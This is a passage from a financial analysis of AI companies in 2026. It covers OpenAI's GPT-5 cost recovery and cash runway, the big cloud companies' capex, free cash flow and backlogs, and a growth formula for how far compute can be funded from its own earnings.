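*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Epoch AI, 2026) examines whether OpenAI earned back the cost of developing GPT-5. It compares the gross profit on all of OpenAI's sales while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August to December 2025, with the company's research and development spending in the four months before the launch. Revenue was about $6 billion and serving costs were about $3 billion, so gross profit was about $3 billion, or roughly 60% of the approximately $5 billion spent on development. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed almost seven months to recover the spending, but it replaced GPT-5 as its leading model after four months.

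Epoch AI built these estimates from press reports, so each could be far from the true figure. The choice of four months is also debatable, because some of that research went into other products or later models, and some of the work behind GPT-5 was older. The calculation also ignores that a model can win customers who stay for its successor. But gross profit has to cover sales, administration and much else before any is left to repay research. With those costs included, Epoch AI found that OpenAI made a small loss on GPT-5 even before counting the cost of developing it.

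OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which later leaked, allow a second test. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports revenue of $13.07 billion and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. This gives a gross margin of 43%, slightly below Epoch AI's estimate. Research and development cost $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. Following Amodei's logic, the next table compares each year's research and development spending with the next year's gross profit. It assumes the same gross margin in 2026 as in 2025.

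| Research year | Research and development | Next year's revenue | Next year's gross profit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.8 billion | $13.1 billion | $5.6 billion | 71% |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion | $35 billion (forecast) | $14.9 billion | 78% |

OpenAI's revenue was 1.7 to 1.8 times the previous year's research spending, close to the ratio in Amodei's example. It did not recover that spending because serving customers took more than half of the revenue. A gross margin of 55% in 2026 would recover the 2025 research spending. OpenAI may have reached that margin, helped by lower costs per token and a larger share of business customers, but price cuts work against it. The result looks worse after sales and marketing, which cost $5.73 billion in 2025, slightly more than the entire gross profit.

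Amodei's argument fits his own company, Anthropic, much better than it fits OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly spent about $4.1 billion on training compute in 2025 and made a gross profit of nearly $14 billion in the first half of 2026. So a model can earn back its training cost several times over, but OpenAI's models apparently had not done so by the end of 2025.

A model that earns back its cost may still not fund its successor. If it returns twice its cost, it can pay for a successor that costs twice as much. In Amodei's example the successor costs ten times as much, so investors have to supply the remaining four-fifths. They also have to believe that the successor will sell as well as the old model did, and GPT-6.2 shows that it may not.

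### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI told Fortune that it is "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business" and that its annualized revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that business customers bring in more than half of all revenue. If their quarterly revenue doubled as well, they accounted for at least three-quarters of the quarter's growth. This is an achievement for a company that started with consumers, but it happened before the stall, so it is not evidence against the reports about October and November.

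OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The finance chief, Sarah Friar, said on December 3 that the rate had risen from $2 billion to $3 billion in less than a month. The $3 billion is the revenue from Cyber Monday, about $8 million, multiplied by 365, and Cyber Monday is one of the busiest days for online shopping in the United States. Ads could become a large business given how many people use ChatGPT for free, but even at $3 billion a year they would supply only 6% of OpenAI's revenue.

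OpenAI also announced on December 2 that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying subscribers. If each paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, or about half of annualized revenue. Subscriptions are steadier than usage fees, since subscribers don't usually cancel as soon as a rival model comes out. But a subscriber who starts using ChatGPT twice as much costs OpenAI more and pays the same flat fee. OpenAI would need about 200 million more subscribers at $20 a month to add $50 billion a year.

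OpenAI sells cybersecurity products under the name Daybreak but hasn't disclosed their sales, so outsiders can't judge how much they add to its revenue. A spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company was finding "significant new commercial opportunities" in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's recent decisions suggest that management takes the stall seriously. According to 虎嗅网, Brockman told staff in an internal memo that until the company goes public, its main measure of success will be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of users. This measure gives more weight to work that brings in money soon. OpenAI also reversed a decision to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX and now called Grok Build.

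### How long the money lasts

Raising money used to be easy for OpenAI. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Amazon invested $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank invested $30 billion each. Almost three-quarters of the money came from Amazon and Nvidia, which sell OpenAI computing or chips, so the investment raises the same question about circular financing as the deals described earlier. The round grew to $122 billion in March.

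The current round has gone much worse. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion. Investors complained about how fast it was spending and how little they could see of its accounts. By November 6 it had raised about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had to give investors more time. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) adds that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. AI shares were falling at the time, so OpenAI didn't cause all of the trouble itself.

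OpenAI used $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026, so a total of $45 billion for the year means nearly $14 billion in each of the other three quarters. At that rate, the $20 billion round would last a little over four months.

杨 reports that OpenAI had more than $100 billion of cash at the end of September, and a source told Fortune that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. Adding the $11 billion to the lower figure and subtracting a quarter's cash use leaves about $97 billion at the start of 2027.

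OpenAI's forecasts also imply that it plans to spend about $145 billion in 2027, the sum of $105 billion in revenue and $40 billion in cash use, compared with $80 billion in 2026. The table shows what happens if OpenAI makes all those payments and revenue falls short, assuming that revenue is received as cash and that OpenAI raises no more funds.

| Revenue in 2027 | Cash used | Cash left at the end of 2027 |
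|---|---|---|
| $105 billion, as forecast | $40 billion | $57 billion |
| $75 billion | $70 billion | $27 billion |
| $50 billion, no growth | $95 billion | $2 billion |

The last row is too pessimistic, because some costs fall when customers buy less, and OpenAI would surely cut its research budget or delay new sites before running out of cash. But in the middle row, revenue still more than doubles from 2026, and OpenAI would be left with less than five months of cash at that year's burn rate.

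Doubts about whether OpenAI can meet its commitments are already affecting its suppliers. Oracle borrowed heavily to build the capacity it has promised OpenAI, and on December 4 Reuters reported that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had reached a record. If borrowing becomes too expensive for Oracle, some of OpenAI's capacity could arrive late or not at all. That would cut OpenAI's bill while growth is slow but leave it short of chips if customers return.

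OpenAI hopes to go public in 2027. Two investors told the Financial Times that unless sentiment improves quickly, OpenAI may have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion, which would require it to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount.

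## Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta: cash earned against capital spent

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta started from a much stronger position than OpenAI, which has to find new investors whenever its spending exceeds its revenue. Advertising, shopping and software already earned the four companies more cash than they needed. That surplus has shrunk quickly, and in the third quarter of 2026 only Microsoft of the four still had positive free cash flow.

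| $ billion, third quarter of 2026 | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | probably below 64 | 45.2 | +18.6 |

*五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) collected the free cash flow figures from the companies' results. Amazon's capex comes from *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), and its operating cash flow is calculated by adding that capex to its free cash flow. Together, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent $1.38 on capex for every dollar of operating cash flow.

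Over twelve months, the four companies still had a combined surplus of $62.4 billion, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon (2026) reported that its free cash flow over the same period fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion, although its operating cash flow rose by 29%.

### Why the four rows aren't fully comparable

The companies differ in how they treat finance leases, which resemble purchases on credit. Suppose each company leases $100 million of servers this way and repays $20 million of the price each year for five years.

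| | Capex in year 1 | Capex in each of years 2–5 | Effect on free cash flow, before interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Alphabet | 0 | 0 | none |
| Meta | $20 million | $20 million | −$20 million a year |
| Microsoft | $100 million | 0 | none |

Meta's free cash flow is therefore the strictest measure of the four. Microsoft's capex figure includes leased equipment that its free cash flow does not subtract, so adding the two probably overstates its operating cash flow. The difference is currently small for Amazon. Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases and gets capex of $78.7 billion instead of $75.9 billion.

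Microsoft's surplus was also larger because outside suppliers delivered some data center capacity late, which kept its spending below the roughly $50 billion it had planned for the quarter. Even if it had paid another $5 billion in cash, its free cash flow would have been nearly $14 billion. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) reports that finance leases made up a smaller share of Microsoft's spending than before. If that continues, more of its spending will reduce free cash flow immediately.

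Two one-off costs made Alphabet's quarter look worse than its underlying business. Operating cash flow fell 13% even though operating income rose 30%, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). The company paid a $5.2 billion European fine and put $3.2 billion into inventory, largely to support sales of its TPU chips as complete systems. Without those two payments, free cash flow would have been about −$0.7 billion instead of −$9.1 billion. Over the first nine months of the year, Alphabet's operations brought in $127.1 billion and its capex was $132.0 billion, so it spent slightly more than it earned.

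### Spending plans for 2026 and 2027

The four companies' capital spending in the third quarter was more than $210 billion by Fitzgerald's count, 84% more than a year earlier. Their capital spending forecasts for 2026 total $720–740 billion.

| Forecast for 2026 | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | more than $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
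| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Even the October total may be too low. To reach their forecasts, Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter and Meta has to spend $49–59 billion. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion. Subtracting these three companies' spending so far from Fitzgerald's total suggests that Amazon had spent about $177 billion by the end of September. Amazon's capex would have to drop to about $43 billion in the fourth quarter to stay at $220 billion for the year, and Amazon told investors nothing that suggests a drop that large.

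For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald also quotes a forecast that spending will "accelerate", which probably comes from Microsoft or Meta. None of these forecasts includes a number. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely, and 王 reports an industry estimate of $1.3 trillion.

### Cloud growth and the backlog behind it

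Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent much of their new hardware to customers, and that business is growing fast.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth in a year | Operating profit | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% | $17.8 billion | $578 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | – | $677 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $11.1 billion | $568 billion |

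The Google Cloud revenue and profit come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and the Azure revenue comes from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Microsoft reports Azure's profit only as part of a larger segment that also includes its Office software. The $677 billion in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* covers all its commercial contracts, including some unrelated to AI.

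The three cloud businesses took in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, or $157 billion more at a yearly rate. Google Cloud's operating profit tripled, and its margin rose from about 24% to 36%. But part of its growth came from selling TPU systems outright, and Google has to find new buyers every quarter to keep that revenue.

The three companies' combined backlog is $1.8 trillion, more than four years of revenue at the current pace. Much of it depends on OpenAI and Anthropic. If nearly all of the $250 billion OpenAI promised Microsoft and the $138 billion it promised Amazon is still unspent, its contracts make up about 37% of Microsoft's backlog and 24% of Amazon's. Anthropic has promised its suppliers about $900 billion, equal to half of the combined backlog, but it owes a good part of that to suppliers other than these three, including SpaceX and the Broadcom leasing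 vehicle.

Anthropic can probably keep paying for several years, but OpenAI could run out of cash by the end of 2027 if its revenue stops growing and it makes every planned payment. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter, though the article is partly machine-written and the figure may be unreliable. If it is right, OpenAI paid Microsoft as much as it received from customers, and investors covered its other costs.

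If OpenAI cut back, Microsoft could probably rent the capacity to other customers at first. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). But much of this backlog is for data centers that will open years from now, when the shortage may be over.

Alphabet's commitments to suppliers also exceed its backlog, the amount customers have contracted to pay it. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports purchase commitments of $924.4 billion for chips, servers and electricity, but also for video rights. Leases that have not yet started add $130.5 billion. Alphabet has also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion for other companies' data centers and power equipment, so it may have to pay if the tenants don't. A collapse in demand for AI could therefore both reduce its revenue and increase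 its bills. The backlog includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake.

### Profits from older businesses

All four companies had large profits before they began spending heavily on AI. Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $39.2 billion in the third quarter. Microsoft's total operating profit was $45.9 billion, much of it from software that companies renew every year. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in revenue, and Meta sells hardly any computing to others.

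Amazon has less profit from other businesses to spend on its cloud. Its businesses outside AWS earned an operating profit of $10.3 billion on more than three times AWS's sales. AWS earned the remaining 63% of the company's operating profit, so Amazon relies mostly on AWS to pay for AWS's expansion.

These older profits let a company build before it finds customers, without a lender checking each contract as CoreWeave's lenders do. They also make poor investments easier to miss, because advertising profits can pay for a chip however little it later earns.

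AI might also weaken the businesses that pay for it. Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Chittum reports that some investors fear people are using AI for tasks they used to do through Search, and Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its results. Search is still growing, and one slow quarter is weak evidence that AI is hurting it. But a 10% fall in Google Services' operating profit would cost Alphabet about $16 billion a year, which it would have to replace with cloud profit or outside money.

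Better recommendations and ad targeting presumably explain some of Meta's 26% revenue growth, but nobody outside the company can say how much, so its return on AI is hard to measure. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) attributes the fall in profit largely to a $9.9 billion legal charge. Without that charge, operating profit would have grown about 11%, less than half as fast as revenue. Some of the extra cost comes from Muse, Meta's AI agent, which the company says takes a lot of computing to run. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

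### Borrowing and selling shares

In the third quarter, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes (a form of bond) and $12.4 billion of new shares, and stopped buying back its own stock. The $41.1 billion it raised was 4.5 times its cash shortfall. Alphabet seems to have raised most of it for the fourth quarter. If operating cash flow stays at $42 billion and capex rises to $63–73 billion, Alphabet will be $21–31 billion short, and the money left over from the third quarter would just about cover that.

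Alphabet can easily afford to borrow on this scale. At a hypothetical interest rate of 5%, the new notes would cost it $1.4 billion a year, less than 1% of its operating profit. CoreWeave, by contrast, pays 23% of its revenue in interest.

When analysts worried about cash, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said "We can fund this plan". The company's reported profit overstates the cash it has for that plan. Amazon (2026) reported second-quarter net income of $62.6 billion, but that included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income, mainly from the rising value of its investments in Anthropic. Amazon can't spend that gain on chips unless it sells some of the stake or borrows against it. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon could lose a large customer and much of the stake's value at the same time.

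Meta uses partners' money to build some of its data centers. It owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. Its partners therefore supply about $33 billion that would otherwise have been Meta's capex, and Meta will repay them through rent. Meta also plans to list a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to support future investment.

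Earlier in the year, the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings forecast negative free operating cash flow for these four companies plus Oracle and SpaceX in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only by 2029, 王 reports. If capex reaches $1 trillion or more in 2027, the recovery could easily come later, unless cloud profits also grow faster than S&P expected.

Some of the pressure comes from the shortage of computing capacity. S&P Global (2026) noted in July that Alphabet was renting extra capacity from other cloud companies, which costs more than using its own and would reduce its margins. Like Anthropic, Alphabet is paying more because it couldn't build fast enough.

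### How much revenue would justify the spending?

In June 2024, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia published a simple estimate that became the best-known version of the revenue-gap method. He started with Nvidia's sales, which he expected to reach a pace of $150 billion a year by the end of 2024. Chips are about half the cost of a data center, so he doubled the figure to $300 billion. The companies that use the data centers need a margin too, which he put at 50%, so he doubled it again:

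**Revenue needed = chip sales × 2 × 2 = $600 billion**

The gap was the difference between the $600 billion and actual AI revenue, which was then a small fraction of that amount. One year's hardware has to bring in the $600 billion over its whole life, or $120 billion a year if it lasts five years. The industry would need $600 billion a year only if companies kept buying the same amount of hardware every year until the first purchases wore out.

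By autumn 2026, annualized revenue was about $80 billion at Anthropic and about $50 billion at OpenAI, putting these two companies alone past $120 billion. Cahn was right that revenue fell far short in 2024, but there are now enough customers that they could plausibly justify that year's hardware. However, the revenue needed has also risen, because the two companies rely on the much larger amounts of hardware bought in 2025 and 2026 to earn what they do now.

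The four companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. That already includes buildings, so only the second doubling in Cahn's method applies. The required revenue is then $1.46 trillion, or about $290 billion a year for five years. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt must earn $8.5 billion a year on an outlay of $41 billion. At that ratio, cloud operators must earn $151 billion a year on the planned spending. If model companies pass 60% of their revenue to operators, as in Tunguz's example, final customers have to pay about $250 billion a year, which is close to the figure from Cahn's method.

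Both results overstate what sales of AI models must bring in, because Amazon's capex also pays for warehouse robots and satellites, and Meta expects its return from advertising. But the $250–290 billion a year covers only the hardware from 2026. If the companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, the same calculations add $345–400 billion a year.

SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) reports a November 2025 forecast by theCUBE Research that spending on AI data centers across the industry would total nearly $4 trillion by 2030, against just under $2 trillion of revenue from them over the same period. The firm expected yearly revenue to pass yearly spending in about 2032, with recovery of all the earlier spending taking longer. It attributed the slow start to customers' poor data, the time companies need to reorganize their work, and shortages of power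 and skilled labor.

A year later, revenue and spending are both well ahead of that forecast. TheCUBE expected revenue to grow from $8 billion in 2024 to $780 billion in 2030, or about 115% a year. Steady growth at that rate would give $37 billion in 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI alone will probably take in about $88 billion. TheCUBE also picked the wrong leader. It expected Google and Anthropic to earn a combined $130 billion in 2030, and Anthropic may pass that on its own in 2027. It expected OpenAI's annualized revenue to reach $100 billion in 2027, but that revenue has been flat since September and would have to double to get there.

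Spending has also run ahead of theCUBE's forecast. It expected the world's data center spending to reach about $1 trillion a year in 2031, but these four companies alone may reach that in 2027. If their capex then stays at $1 trillion a year, and AI revenue grows 50% a year from $88 billion in 2026, revenue passes capex in 2032, the same year theCUBE forecast. If revenue doubles every year, it passes capex in 2030, and if it grows 30% a year, in 2036. The real date could be earlier, because this leaves out every other company's AI revenue, or much later, because capex may rise above $1 trillion.

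### Is the hardware paying back?

The crossover date is a poor measure of payback because it depends on how fast companies expand as well as on what each chip earns. It shows roughly when the industry could stop relying on money from other sources. In the first section's example, a company that doubled its fleet every year had negative free cash flow throughout, even though each asset paid back in two and a half years.

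A better test is to compare the extra cash a business earns with what it spent earlier. Google Cloud's operating profit was $7.5 billion higher in the third quarter than a year before, or $30 billion annualized. Adding back the rise in Alphabet's depreciation, $11 billion annualized, gives about $41 billion of extra cash a year. How quickly that cash repays the hardware depends on which earlier spending produced it.

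| Alphabet's capex that produced the growth | Amount | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2025, if hardware takes a year to start earning | $78 billion | 1.9 years |
| Year to March 2026, if it takes six months | $110 billion | 2.7 years |
| Year to September 2026, if it starts at once | $160 billion | 3.9 years |

Jassy's figure of 6 to 24 months between paying and billing suggests that the first two rows are more accurate. The calculation makes Google Cloud look better by including profit from TPU sales, which don't use Alphabet's data centers, but worse by assigning it the cost of hardware that also runs Search and Google's own AI products.

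AWS gives a similar result without hardware sales to outsiders. Its capex was about $25 billion in the third quarter of 2025, an annual rate of $101 billion, and its yearly operating profit has since risen by $25 billion. On profit alone, payback takes four years. If depreciating the new equipment over six years raises AWS's total depreciation by the full $17 billion a year, adding that back to profit shortens payback to 2.4 years. The actual payback period is probably in between, since some new servers replace old ones whose depreciation has ended.

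The cloud companies seem to be recovering the cost of their hardware well within its useful life, even while their free cash flow is negative. High rents during the shortage help, as do payments OpenAI makes with investors' money. If Google Cloud's profit had risen by only $7 billion a year instead of $30 billion, the $110 billion in the middle row would have taken six years to recover, about as long as the servers last.

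Rising depreciation will make it harder for revenue to keep up with costs over the next two years. Alphabet told investors that 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years. If it spends $200 billion in 2026 in the same proportion and the buildings last 20 years on average, the new assets will add about $25 billion a year to depreciation, equal to three-quarters of the current level. In the third quarter, Alphabet's depreciation rose 49% and Google Cloud's revenue rose 103%. If depreciation instead rose 103% and revenue 49%, the newer hardware would be earning much less per dollar than the old.

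About 75% of Microsoft's capex now goes on short-lived equipment such as chips, compared with 50% a year earlier. That equipment can start earning sooner than a building can, but Microsoft will also have to replace it sooner. This leaves less time to recover the spending, so slow payback would hurt Microsoft more.

The clearest bad sign would be free cash flow that stayed negative after capital spending stopped growing. If Alphabet held its capex at the third quarter's $51.4 billion, operating cash flow would have to rise by 21% to cover it. Operating cash flow grew 13% over the first nine months of 2026, and at that rate it would cover the capex in about 19 months. If that took three or four years instead, the hardware would be close to the end of its life before it had earned enough to pay for its replacement.

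## How fast computing capacity can grow on its own earnings

The cloud companies seem to recover the cost of their hardware well within its useful life, but they are buying new hardware faster than earnings from their existing hardware can fund. The fastest growth those earnings could fund depends on how much each dollar of hardware earns, how soon it starts earning and how long it lasts.

### The growth formula

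Suppose a company spends everything its hardware earns on more hardware. It doesn't borrow or sell shares, and it pays no tax, interest or dividends. Each dollar of hardware earns *c* dollars a year after running costs, for *T* years, starting *L* years after the company pays for it. If purchases grow at a steady rate *g*, earnings exactly cover them when

**1 = *c* × e^(−*gL*) × (1 − e^(−*gT*)) ÷ *g***

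Purchases grow continuously at an annual rate *g*, so they multiply by e^*g* each year, where e is about 2.718. They double every year when *g* is 0.69.

The 1 on the left is a dollar of new purchases. On the right, *c* is what a dollar of working hardware earns in a year, so 1 ÷ *c* is the payback period once the hardware is running. The term e^(−*gL*) accounts for the delay, because hardware that starts earning today was bought *L* years ago, when the company was buying less. If purchases double every year and the delay is one year, the company was buying half as much then as it is now.

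The rest of the formula adds up all the purchases still in service, relative to the current yearly rate of buying. With yearly doubling and a five-year life, the sum is only 1.40 because the earlier purchases were so small. Capacity can therefore double every year only if the hardware pays for itself in 1.4 years with no delay, or 0.7 years with a one-year delay. Tripling every year requires a payback period of 0.9 years with no delay, or 0.3 years with a one-year delay.

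The growth rate *g* is also the hardware's internal rate of return. To calculate that return, an investor multiplies cash arriving *s* years from now by e^(−*gs*). In the growing company, purchases made *s* years ago equal today's purchases multiplied by the same factor, so both calculations lead to the same equation. The asset in the first section, which cost 100 and earned 40 a year, had a return of 28.6% when its cash arrived at the end of each year. Here the cash arrives throughout the year, which raises the return to 38%.

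The table shows the yearly growth in spending that hardware with a five-year life can fund.

| Payback once running | No delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 170% | 72% | 48% |
| 1.5 years | 90% | 47% | 33% |
| 2 years | 56% | 33% | 24% |
| 2.5 years | 38% | 24% | 17% |

Delay slows growth most when hardware pays back quickly. Amazon's gap of 6 to 24 months between spending and billing spans most of the delays in the table. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install equipment after delivery, and by the end of that year it took only weeks. But delays may get longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to go from first plans to a working product.

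### Older chips and training

The formula so far assumes that a five-year-old chip earns as much as a new one. If earnings instead fall at a continuous rate *d* as the hardware ages, the last part becomes (1 − e^(−(*g*+*d*)*T*)) ÷ (*g* + *d*).

Hardware that starts out earning its full cost per year, with a one-year delay, can fund growth of 72% a year if its earnings stay constant. If *d* is 0.3, which means earnings fall 26% a year, that growth drops to 44%, while the payback period only lengthens from 12 months to 14. If earnings fall more slowly, at the 18% a year seen in A100 rents, growth would be 53%.

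With the 26% decline, five years of earnings add up to 2.6 times the starting yearly rate. Hardware that would take longer than 2.6 years to pay back at its starting rate never recovers its cost, so it can't fund growth.

Training reduces growth further because chips used for it bring in no revenue at first. If a share *s* of the hardware goes to training, *c* falls to *c* × (1 − *s*). Using a quarter of the hardware for training would reduce growth from 44% to 28%, and using half would reduce it to 10%.

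Training can still pay for itself by raising what the serving chips earn. If half the chips are used for training, each of the others must earn twice as much to support the same growth.

About 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to work other than serving customers. If its chips were divided the same way, and their earnings didn't fall with age, each dollar of serving hardware would have to earn $3.70 a year to fund 72% growth. SemiAnalysis's estimate of $60 million in revenue per megawatt, on an outlay of $41 million, comes to about $1.46 per dollar spent. Anthropic isn't unusual in spending heavily on computing that doesn't serve customers. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's estimates, reports that the Chinese lab Z.ai spent 58% of its whole budget on computing for research and training in the first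 half of 2025.

### A company that rents

A company that rents its chips needs no money up front, so the payback period of the hardware doesn't limit its growth directly. It needs enough revenue from the capacity it already uses to pay for the capacity it is adding. If each dollar of compute brings in *R* dollars of revenue after a wait of *w* years, and other costs take a share *o* of revenue, compute spending can multiply each year by at most

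**(*R* × (1 − *o*))^(1 ÷ *w*)**

In the third quarter, Anthropic brought in $1.72 of revenue per dollar spent on compute. Its other costs were about 27% of revenue, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges, which left $1.26 per dollar of compute. If new capacity takes a year to bring in that revenue, Anthropic can increase its compute spending by 26% a year without outside money. The limit rises to 58% a year if it takes six months, and to about 150% if it takes three. These limits are probably somewhat low, because the compute spending behind the $1.72 includes capacity that Anthropic had only just begun to rent.

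OpenAI can't yet fund any growth in computing capacity from its own earnings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 figure. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion, or 70 cents per dollar of compute, so it would need investors' money even if it had no other costs.

Renters also have to order capacity long before they know how much they will need. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026), Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, warns that small changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to very different outcomes. Over two years, revenue grows to 7.8 times its starting level at 2% a week and 21.6 times at 3%. A company that ordered for the faster rate and got the slower one would have almost three times the capacity it needed.

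Someone still has to pay for the chips before they earn revenue. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind one part of Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google's TPU systems and lent $15.2 billion to build data centers.

It therefore helps to treat Anthropic and the owners of its hardware as a single business. *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes an interview in which Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis puts the usual cost of compute at $10–15 million per megawatt per year. At $1.72 of revenue per dollar spent on compute, a megawatt brings in $17–26 million a year. After Anthropic's other costs and $1 million for running the site, $12–18 million is left to cover the $41 million cost of hardware and buildings. Payback takes 2.3 to 3.5 years, and with a one-year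 delay the combined business could fund growth of only 11% to 27% a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a slightly lower hardware and building cost of $38 million per megawatt, which would raise these growth rates by a few percentage points.

Anthropic might be able to pay for 2.5-fold growth on its own, but Anthropic and its suppliers together can't pay for even a 30% increase. Lenders and the suppliers' shareholders provide most of the difference.

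### Revenue has to keep up

All these growth rates hold only if new hardware earns as much per dollar spent as the old hardware did when it was new. That depends on customers buying more computing each year at prices that don't fall too quickly.

Epoch AI estimates in the same May article that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If the price of a unit of computing falls 23% a year, a dollar of new hardware earns as much as it did a year earlier. If the price falls 40%, a dollar of new hardware earns 0.78 times (1.3 × 0.6) as much as it did a year earlier. A payback period of one year then becomes 1.3 years for the next year's purchases and 1.6 years for the year after. The company's older hardware also earns 40% less each year, so growth slows even if customers use every chip.

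For tokens, the effect depends on how much more customers use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Even if companies sold all the extra output, a price drop of more than 78% would reduce their revenue. For revenue to keep up with the 84% growth in the four cloud companies' capex, prices could fall by no more than 60%.

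Demand looked strong enough in the spring. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year at constant prices, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. It expected large models to become more expensive to use and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Chip rents rose over the following months, as the forecast implied, but reports of unsold servers had appeared by early December.

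The tenfold figure is weaker evidence of paying demand, because it comes partly from Google's token counts, which include free search summaries. Bajarin adds that models generate long chains of hidden reasoning, which use computing without necessarily bringing in more revenue. He expects business budgets alone to be too small to pay for the large cloud companies' expansion.

Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest of those rates, a tenfold rise in use over a year would increase revenue by only 11% if customers stayed at the same level of performance. Revenue has grown much faster than that because customers keep moving to newer, more expensive models. Self-funded growth therefore depends on further training to keep improving the models.

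### The cases compared with measured growth

The next table applies the formula to the payback periods from earlier sections, assuming a five-year life and steady earnings. The last column also includes the 30% yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar.

| Hardware | Payback once running | Assumed delay | Growth in spending it can fund | Yearly growth in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 1.9 years | 1 year | 35% | 1.8× |
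| Google Cloud, shorter delay | 2.7 years | 6 months | 25% | 1.6× |
| AWS | 2.4–4.0 years | 1 year | 7–25% | 1.4–1.6× |
| CoreWeave's contracts when it went public | 2.5 years | 3 months | 33% | 1.7× |
| SpaceX's original lease to Anthropic | 1.0–1.7 years | 6 months | 53–99% | 2.0–2.6× |
| Anthropic and its hardware owners combined | 2.3–3.5 years | 1 year | 11–27% | 1.4–1.7× |

Most of these figures are on the high side, because better new chips usually reduce what old ones earn. If Google Cloud's earnings per chip fell 26% a year, the 35% in the first row would drop to 12%. Longer-lived servers and buildings would offset some of that drop.

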